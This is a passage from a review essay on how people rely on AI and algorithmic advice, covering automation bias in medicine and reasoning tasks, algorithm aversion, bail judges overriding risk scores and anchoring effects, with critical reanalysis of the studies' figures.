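A 2026 eye-tracking study tested omission errors by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases with and without an AI program's prompts. For cases with cancers that the program had missed, Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had the program. So the readers seem to have treated an unmarked image as advice that there was nothing to find. However, the study had only ten readers, and the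 researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many program errors.

Inexperience also appeared to matter in a small study of autism diagnosis. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave clinicians real case notes with a program's suggested diagnosis. When the program was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7 per cent of the time. The paper's percentages imply that this comparison rests on only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians.

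### Doctors who had trained in using AI

Dratsch and colleagues tested advice that consisted of a single suggested category. A language model gives reasons with its diagnosis, which might make its mistakes either easier to spot or more convincing. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

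*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, which a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

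Physicians scored an average of 84.9 per cent with unchanged recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1 per cent in the group given planted errors. That group's averages include three cases without errors. If all the harm fell on the altered cases, the scores for those cases dropped by about 28 points.

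The trial shows that physicians can finish a course on AI and still be misled, even when they are free to ignore the advice. Every participant had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

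### Reasoning puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what happens when people can open a chatbot but don't have to. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten first.

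Some participants had access to GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

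Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Correct answers therefore raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by 14, which the paper's abstract gives as 15. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

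Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keep control of the reasoning. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether instead of making a particular error.

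The experiments, however, recorded answers, not deliberation. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted every participant who opened it and gave its answer as surrendering. Its wrong answer was the one that most tempts people without help, and participants working alone solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Some of those who "surrendered" would therefore have given the same answer anyway. Suppose that those who opened the chat would also have solved 45.8 per cent without it. They rejected the wrong answer 20.2 per cent of the time, so they solved at most that share. The wrong advice then lowered their success rate by at least 25.6 percentage points. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the 80 per cent acceptance rate suggests.

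Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Every participant also got one puzzle without the chatbot as a baseline. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, and its last two columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice.

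| Condition | Without the chatbot (everyone) | Chatbot right (regular users) | Chatbot wrong (regular users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in all three columns. People in a hurry who had a correct chatbot still did far better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people in a hurry solved only about one puzzle in eight.

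When people received both payment and feedback, they rejected 42.3 per cent of wrong answers, up from 20.0 per cent. They also became slightly more likely to accept right answers, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Because they received the payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

Even so, regular users with payment and feedback did worse with a wrong chatbot (40.6 per cent) than people in the same condition did without one (64.2 per cent). The gap was 24 points, compared with 16 without payment and feedback. People who tried harder got more answers right on their own, so wrong advice could lower their scores further. The comparison is rough, because regular users may differ from everyone else, but it suggests that motivation improved people's reasoning without fully protecting them from bad advice.

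### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The participants in these studies had to answer, but operators at work can often order another test, ask a colleague or leave a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether advice makes people less willing to leave a question open. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

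In some conditions people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live model | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
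| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, reminder of payment each time | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically, reminder of payment each time | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Across the last three experiments, in the conditions without payment, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly. The advice therefore displaced right answers that people knew or could have worked out, as well as filling gaps with guesses. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

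When AI was available, people asked for advice less often and gave more right answers if they were paid. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this in the three experiments that tested it.

Under this payment scheme, answering pays on average only if a person is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI got 16 per cent of the questions right, declined 8 per cent and got the other 76 per cent wrong. At those rates they would lose about 36 cents over six questions, while people without AI would lose about 3 cents.

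Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings fit a simpler explanation at least as well. People who believe the answer on the screen no longer have a reason to say "I don't know", even if their threshold is as high as before. If only the threshold had fallen, people would have answered more questions while feeling less sure of their answers on average, but they felt much surer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate trust in the AI from the effects of fluency or from a smaller perceived downside to committing to an answer.

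### From susceptibility to everyday harm

These experiments show that people are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm it does in ordinary use, because the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. In the later part of the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong. If inexperienced radiologists always reacted as they did in that experiment, this error rate would make their accuracy 18 percentage points lower than with perfect advice. An error rate of 5 per cent would lower it by only 3 points.

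This calculation assumes that people treat rare errors like common ones, but Parasuraman's research on complacency suggests that they may not. People may become suspicious of a program that is wrong in every third case but stop checking one that has been right for months. The experiments could therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice and understate the chance that an operator misses a particular error.

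Evidence from real screening is more reassuring. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload was 44 per cent lower. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the program hadn't marked them, more cancers should have been found between screenings. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Automation bias may still have occurred in the trial, but any harm it did was too small to show in the overall result. The trial tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme.

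Other programs used outside experiments make many more mistakes. Sánchez cites an independent test of a model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The test did not measure whether staff relied on the alerts.

Following wrong advice has also harmed some patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Because the study looked only at wrong readings, it can't show whether the computer's readings do more good than harm overall.

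Using a program for a long time may also weaken the skills people need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using a program that points out polyps. In examinations without it, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the program was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so differences between the patients in each period could also explain the drop.

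### Whether it was a mistake to follow

Shaw and Nave concede that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Wharton Executive Education repeats the point in *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of their research for managers.

The paper's figures support this. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles across both kinds of trial, and people without it solved 45.8 per cent, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people responded to right and wrong answers as they did in that experiment, a chatbot would need to be right only about 36 per cent of the time to leave them no worse off on average. The advantage disappeared among participants who received payment and feedback, who solved 63.3 per cent with the chatbot available and 64.2 per cent without it.

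Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They had probably used assistants that answer most everyday questions correctly, and they had no indication that the researchers had picked questions to make this one fail. In the same study, three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. A fair standard has to judge operators by what they could have known at the time, as Guo and colleagues argued about hindsight.

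Whether the operator could easily have checked the advice also matters. The film questions were hard to verify without looking elsewhere, but Mosier and Skitka's pilots had instruments in front of them that did not support the fire warning, and shutting down a healthy engine is a serious step. The puzzles were also easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, together they cost $1.20. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had little reason to check, since they earned nothing extra for being right. With money at stake and feedback after each puzzle, people rejected wrong answers twice as often, as one would expect if they weighed the effort of checking against the possible gain. They still accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, even though the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes.

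## Rejecting advice that is right

An operator can also make the mistake of rejecting correct advice. If the program's figure of 60 per cent is correct and the pathologist keeps to 40, the weight of advice is zero and the laboratory gains nothing from the program.

Psychologists worried about people rejecting good algorithmic advice long before modern AI. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than people did. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that such formulas had an average advantage of about 10 per cent. Many professionals still preferred their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one possible cause.

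### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

In their first experiment, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer. They forecast the percentile ranks of real former students among their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model forecast the same ranks from the same facts. Before the paid part, some participants saw how the model did on 15 students, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

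Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Their confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, showed a similar pattern.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
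| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

The result held when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Across the five experiments, participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 per cent of them had seen it do better.

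Losing confidence in a program after seeing it err need not be a bias. In one of the airline experiments, participants who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. Experience also lowered what people expected of themselves, from 17 states to 8, so on this measure they learned from both the model's mistakes and their own. Their error was in choosing between the model and themselves. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55 per cent of those who had seen its results chose it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

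People seem less likely to reject a model when its lead over them is larger. In the student task the model came within five percentiles about 18 per cent of the time and people about 14 per cent, so over 15 practice rounds a participant would typically see two or three successes from the model and two of their own. The model's superiority was much easier to see in the airline task, and the effect was weaker. The published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model in the first experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. In a later series of experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* told participants about a forecaster's previous error and varied its size. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger.

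### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people reject a program because it is imperfect, a designer could let them correct it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal publication 2018) describes three experiments with paid forecasts. Participants were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even by only a few points, and letting them make larger changes made little further difference. Having some control seems to have mattered more to them than how much they had.

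Adjusting a good forecast usually makes it slightly worse. Participants who were allowed to make adjustments still did better overall, because more of them started from the algorithm's forecast instead of their own. Limiting the size of adjustments reduces the damage from bad ones, but it also prevents an operator from correcting a large error. For example, a pathologist who can change the program's figure by only five points can't correct a large overestimate caused by counting inflamed tissue as tumour.

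### People who prefer the algorithm

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. Most of their six experiments used the judge–advisor system. They labeled the advice as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants gave it more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm, whether they were estimating a quantity from a picture or forecasting the popularity of songs.

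The two groups of researchers had set up different comparisons.

| Experiments | Had people seen the algorithm err? | Alternative to the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, most experiments | Some had | Their own forecasts | Those who had seen it err chose it less |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, last experiment | Some had | Another participant's forecasts | The same, but the algorithm was more popular overall |
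| Logg and colleagues, most experiments | No | Advice from other people | People gave the algorithm more weight |
| Logg and colleagues, one experiment | No | For some, their own estimate | The preference for the algorithm was weaker |

The two sets of experiments largely agree where their conditions overlap. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had never seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in a human forecaster. In both sets, participants favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

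The experiments in the previous section may have found so much over-reliance because of the kind of task they used. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Nobody can precisely forecast a student's career, for example, so even the best possible model will often be visibly wrong.

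### Capability and the wish for individual treatment

By 2025, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* had covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) summarizes its explanation for the studies' mixed results. People prefer AI if they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a human. For example, patients may want a doctor to judge a mole even when a program detects skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that their case is unique.

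This account fits part of the earlier evidence. Seeing a program err makes it seem less capable, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually. They did not think this in the task about states and airline passengers. But seeing the model's mistakes put people off it in both tasks, so the effect cannot require a wish for individual treatment.

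The meta-analysis also found that people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so surveys may overstate how willing staff are to use a program. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which is evidence against the idea that it comes mainly from unfamiliarity with technology, but these differences between countries could have many other causes.

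Preferring a human to an algorithm can be reasonable. A patient may value talking with a doctor about a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis being accurate. The preference becomes under-reliance when the doctor rejects advice from a more accurate program and has nothing to add.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how reliance on advice varies with people's background in AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

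When the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, people switched more often for the human than for the AI, but when it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI.

Horowitz and Kahn scored people on an index that combined their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Their statistical model predicts that people with the least background switch after 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions, people in the middle after 25 per cent and people with the most after 16 per cent. They interpret this as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and more balanced reliance among the well informed. They compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

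The rise is better supported than the fall. The paper's coefficients give 16 per cent at an index of 1, but no participant scored above 0.9, where they give about 19 per cent. The best-informed participants may therefore have switched about as often as the least informed. The study also compares different people at one time, so it does not show that people move along this curve as they gain experience.

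A switching rate also cannot show whether people switched in the right cases. If right and wrong suggestions were equally common, as the design suggests, the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, and participants had no way of knowing this. In a separate, more informative analysis of people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. Within this group, people with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the AI.

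### Overrating one's own judgement

An operator who has no bias against the program may still reject its good advice because they overestimate their own ability. The fact-checkers in Moehring's experiment seem to have done this.

Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the payment rule in the student task. Some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five, which made it easier for both the participants and the model to succeed. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 3.20 under the easier rule and 2.67 under the other rules, while their confidence in the model was about the same. Fewer participants chose the model under the easier rule, although it had not become any worse relative to them.

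In the aircraft study, people who got all five practice rounds right switched after 18 per cent of the AI's suggestions, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. A skilled person has good reason to switch less. But participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of the perfect scores were probably luck.

Self-confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it should make people discount human advice too. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched their answers after about 24 per cent of a well-tested human analyst's suggestions, whatever their practice scores. Those with high practice scores discounted the AI's advice but not this analyst's.

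### Never finding out that the program was right

An operator who has no dislike of machines and judges their own ability accurately can still reject good advice. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, of the business school ESMT Berlin, showed this with a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine and learns about its quality from results. For example, a doctor who follows a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy finds out whether the patient has cancer, but one who overrides it takes no biopsy and may never find out.

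Suppose that a doctor thinks a certain kind of lesion is harmless, but a new program recommends a biopsy. The doctor is unsure how good the program is:

- If the program is good, 40 per cent of the lesions it marks in this way are cancerous.
- If it is poor, 5 per cent are.
- The doctor considers a biopsy worthwhile if the chance of cancer is at least 20 per cent.

The doctor begins by thinking the program equally likely to be good or poor. The chance of cancer is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 per cent, so the doctor takes the biopsy. It finds no cancer. A harmless result has a probability of 60 per cent with a good program and 95 per cent with a poor one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the program is good falls to

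(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39

For the next lesion of this kind, the chance of cancer works out at about 18.5 per cent, which is below the doctor's threshold. The doctor overrides the program and takes no biopsy, so learns nothing. The probability stays at 0.39, and the doctor overrides the program every time after that.

If the program is good, the first biopsy will still find nothing harmful 60 per cent of the time. At least six in ten doctors who reason like this would therefore abandon a good program, most of them after a single false alarm. An observer could not tell them from people with algorithm aversion, even though they updated their beliefs correctly at every step. Their mistake, if they have made one, is to value each biopsy only for helping that patient and not also for testing the program.

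The loop depends on which advice the doctor rejects. If the program advises against a biopsy and the doctor takes one anyway, the result shows who was right. If the doctor instead ignores a warning, some patients will return later with cancer, but this feedback is slow and incomplete. Gurkan recommends that people learn from a machine's advice constantly, not just selectively. A hospital could do this by following up a random sample of overridden recommendations, but some patients would then undergo biopsies that their doctors consider unnecessary.

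Biased learning can't explain the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants saw the true result after every practice forecast. It is more likely to matter in ordinary work, where overriding the advice often keeps anyone from seeing the outcome.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In much of the United States, judges use a program that estimates risk to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) examined 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the program in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

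We can't tell from these figures how many overrides were mistakes. Suppose a program scores risk from 1 to 6 and recommends detention only at 6. A stricter judge who also detains everyone scored 5 will overrule the program in all of those cases, even if the judge fully agrees with how it ranks defendants by risk. The judge and the program's designers would then disagree only about how much risk to accept, which the program's accuracy can't settle.

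Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They measured misconduct, meaning that a released defendant failed to appear in court or was arrested for a new crime before the case ended. At equal release rates, a judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how strict to be will do exactly as well as the algorithm. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it, using the fact that cases reached judges almost at random.

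An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 percentage points). On average, misconduct was 2.4 points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than releasing defendants at random, but this estimate is much less certain (standard error 14.1 points). The average misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty, but if the judges had detained the riskiest defendants, the first figure should have been clearly lower.

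The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. As with pathologists A and B, the difference came from which cases they picked. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less skilled ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This looks like a bias, because the other person's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant.

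The study's estimates for each judge are too noisy to identify reliably which judges are in the 10 per cent. Judges might have pursued goals other than preventing misconduct, but the law in this city forbids that, and the results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted offences by their cost to society.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found more successful overrides at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be taken into care or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of being taken into care is high enough, the program marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

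A software fault gave the program some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the correct score would not have marked, so they resisted some of the false alarms.

Staff were better at noticing when the program understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigations in the understated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent in the other cases. Staff were therefore finding families who needed help, not just reproducing the correct score.

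The staff could discover the fault because they heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the program arrived. The bail judges mostly lacked these advantages. Most of their information came from a report that listed the algorithm's own inputs and a few further details, and they generally decided before the hearing. An ordinary forecasting error also doesn't show up in the records.

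The two studies also measured different things. The bail study compared judges' accuracy with the algorithm's, while the child-welfare study compared staff's decisions when scores were right with their decisions when scores were wrong. Staff could override wrong scores more often than right ones and still be less accurate overall than a program that worked properly.

### Other reasons to overrule a program

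A program may predict only part of what matters to a decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline staff also have to consider what the caller said, whether anyone has recently investigated the family and how many investigators are available. A worker can believe the program's score is accurate and still decide that the call should wait.

Operators also consider who will take the blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. The results fit the idea that recommendations change what a judge risks by making a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on a program's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime.

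Elections can make it riskier for judges to reject a program's advice to detain someone, even when the program hasn't changed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges' opinion of the algorithm probably didn't change either, but releasing a high-risk defendant was more dangerous for their careers in the weeks before the election.

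## How first impressions and beliefs filter the advice

Before operators receive a program's advice, they have usually seen a number, formed an impression of the case or made up their minds about the program. A pathologist who has settled on an estimate of 40 per cent will interpret the program's estimate of 60 per cent differently from one who saw the program's estimate before looking at the slide.

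### Two possible anchors

In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration of anchoring, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

A program's figure carries information, so it can be reasonable to move towards it. The sign of anchoring is that the final estimate depends on the order in which someone sees the evidence. Suppose the slide and the program together justify an estimate of 50. A pathologist who sees the program's 60 first and adjusts downwards may stop at 56, while one who first judges 40 from the slide and then sees the 60 may stop at 44. Both have the same information, and an ideal pathologist would reach 50 in either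 order.

The pathologist who stops at 44 has a weight of advice of 0.2. Overconfidence or dislike of machines could produce the same number. If anchoring is the cause, a colleague's estimate would move the pathologist just as little. Anchoring also means that a common remedy, asking operators to answer before they see the advice, can replace the machine's anchor with their own.

### Biases as exponents

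Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe several biases with one formula. For a decision between two answers, such as whether a sample is above or below the 25 per cent threshold, it gives the odds in the operator's mind:

odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The prior odds are what the operator believed before examining the case. The evidence ratio is the likelihood ratio of what the operator sees on the slide, and the advice ratio is the likelihood ratio of the program's output. The operator answers "above" if the resulting odds are greater than 1. When all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for independent evidence, so it leaves out the overlap that causes correlation neglect.

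An exponent above 1 exaggerates a ratio, and one between 0 and 1 discounts it. Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the program by an exponent β above 1. If β is 2, the operator treats advice with a ratio of 3 as if its ratio were 9. They represent confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, by an exponent γ above 1.

The formula describes how much weight each input gets but not why. It leaves out the order of events, so an operator who anchors on an early figure can have the same β as one who thinks too highly of the program.

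### Whether more time loosens the anchor

According to one theory, people adjust too little because adjusting takes effort, so they stop as soon as they reach a plausible answer. If so, more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people recruited online, who used ten facts about a student to predict whether the student would pass a course. After 15 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 36 cases with the AI's prediction in view from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so that anyone who had learned the task had a reason to disagree.

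Participants rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the other cases they disagreed about one time in ten whatever the time limit, so extra time did not simply make them more contrary. However, nobody in this experiment judged the cases without the AI. Ten seconds may be too short to take in ten facts, and a person who hasn't read the evidence has good reason to lean on a program, especially after hearing, as these participants had, that it was 85 per cent accurate. (The predictions they saw were right 58.3 per cent of the time.)

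In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave the AI only seven of the ten facts, so participants had something to add. Some groups got 25 seconds to decide when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The AI alone was right in 60 per cent of cases.

| Group | Right answers, all cases | Right answers when the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|
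| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds each | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people more time where they most needed it barely helped on its own. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, accuracy rose only if participants also saw how confident it was. No group saw the AI's confidence without also having the varying time limits, so the extra time may have contributed nothing. Even the best assisted group scored 18 points lower on these cases than people without the AI. The overall figures don't show this loss because the AI's correct predictions raised accuracy about as much as its wrong ones lowered it.

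### The first few cases with a program

People can also anchor on an early impression of the program itself. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, concludes that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour.

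A large experiment found no such effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables made no measurable difference to how well people judged the rest.

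Beck and colleagues offer two explanations. People may arrive with beliefs about AI that three cases can't change, or they may check each suggestion afresh. Checking was easy because the table with the right figure was on the same screen, so participants had less need for an opinion of the program. Some may also never have formed the bad impression the researchers intended, because they had to notice the early errors themselves. People caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers but only 31 per cent of errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot.

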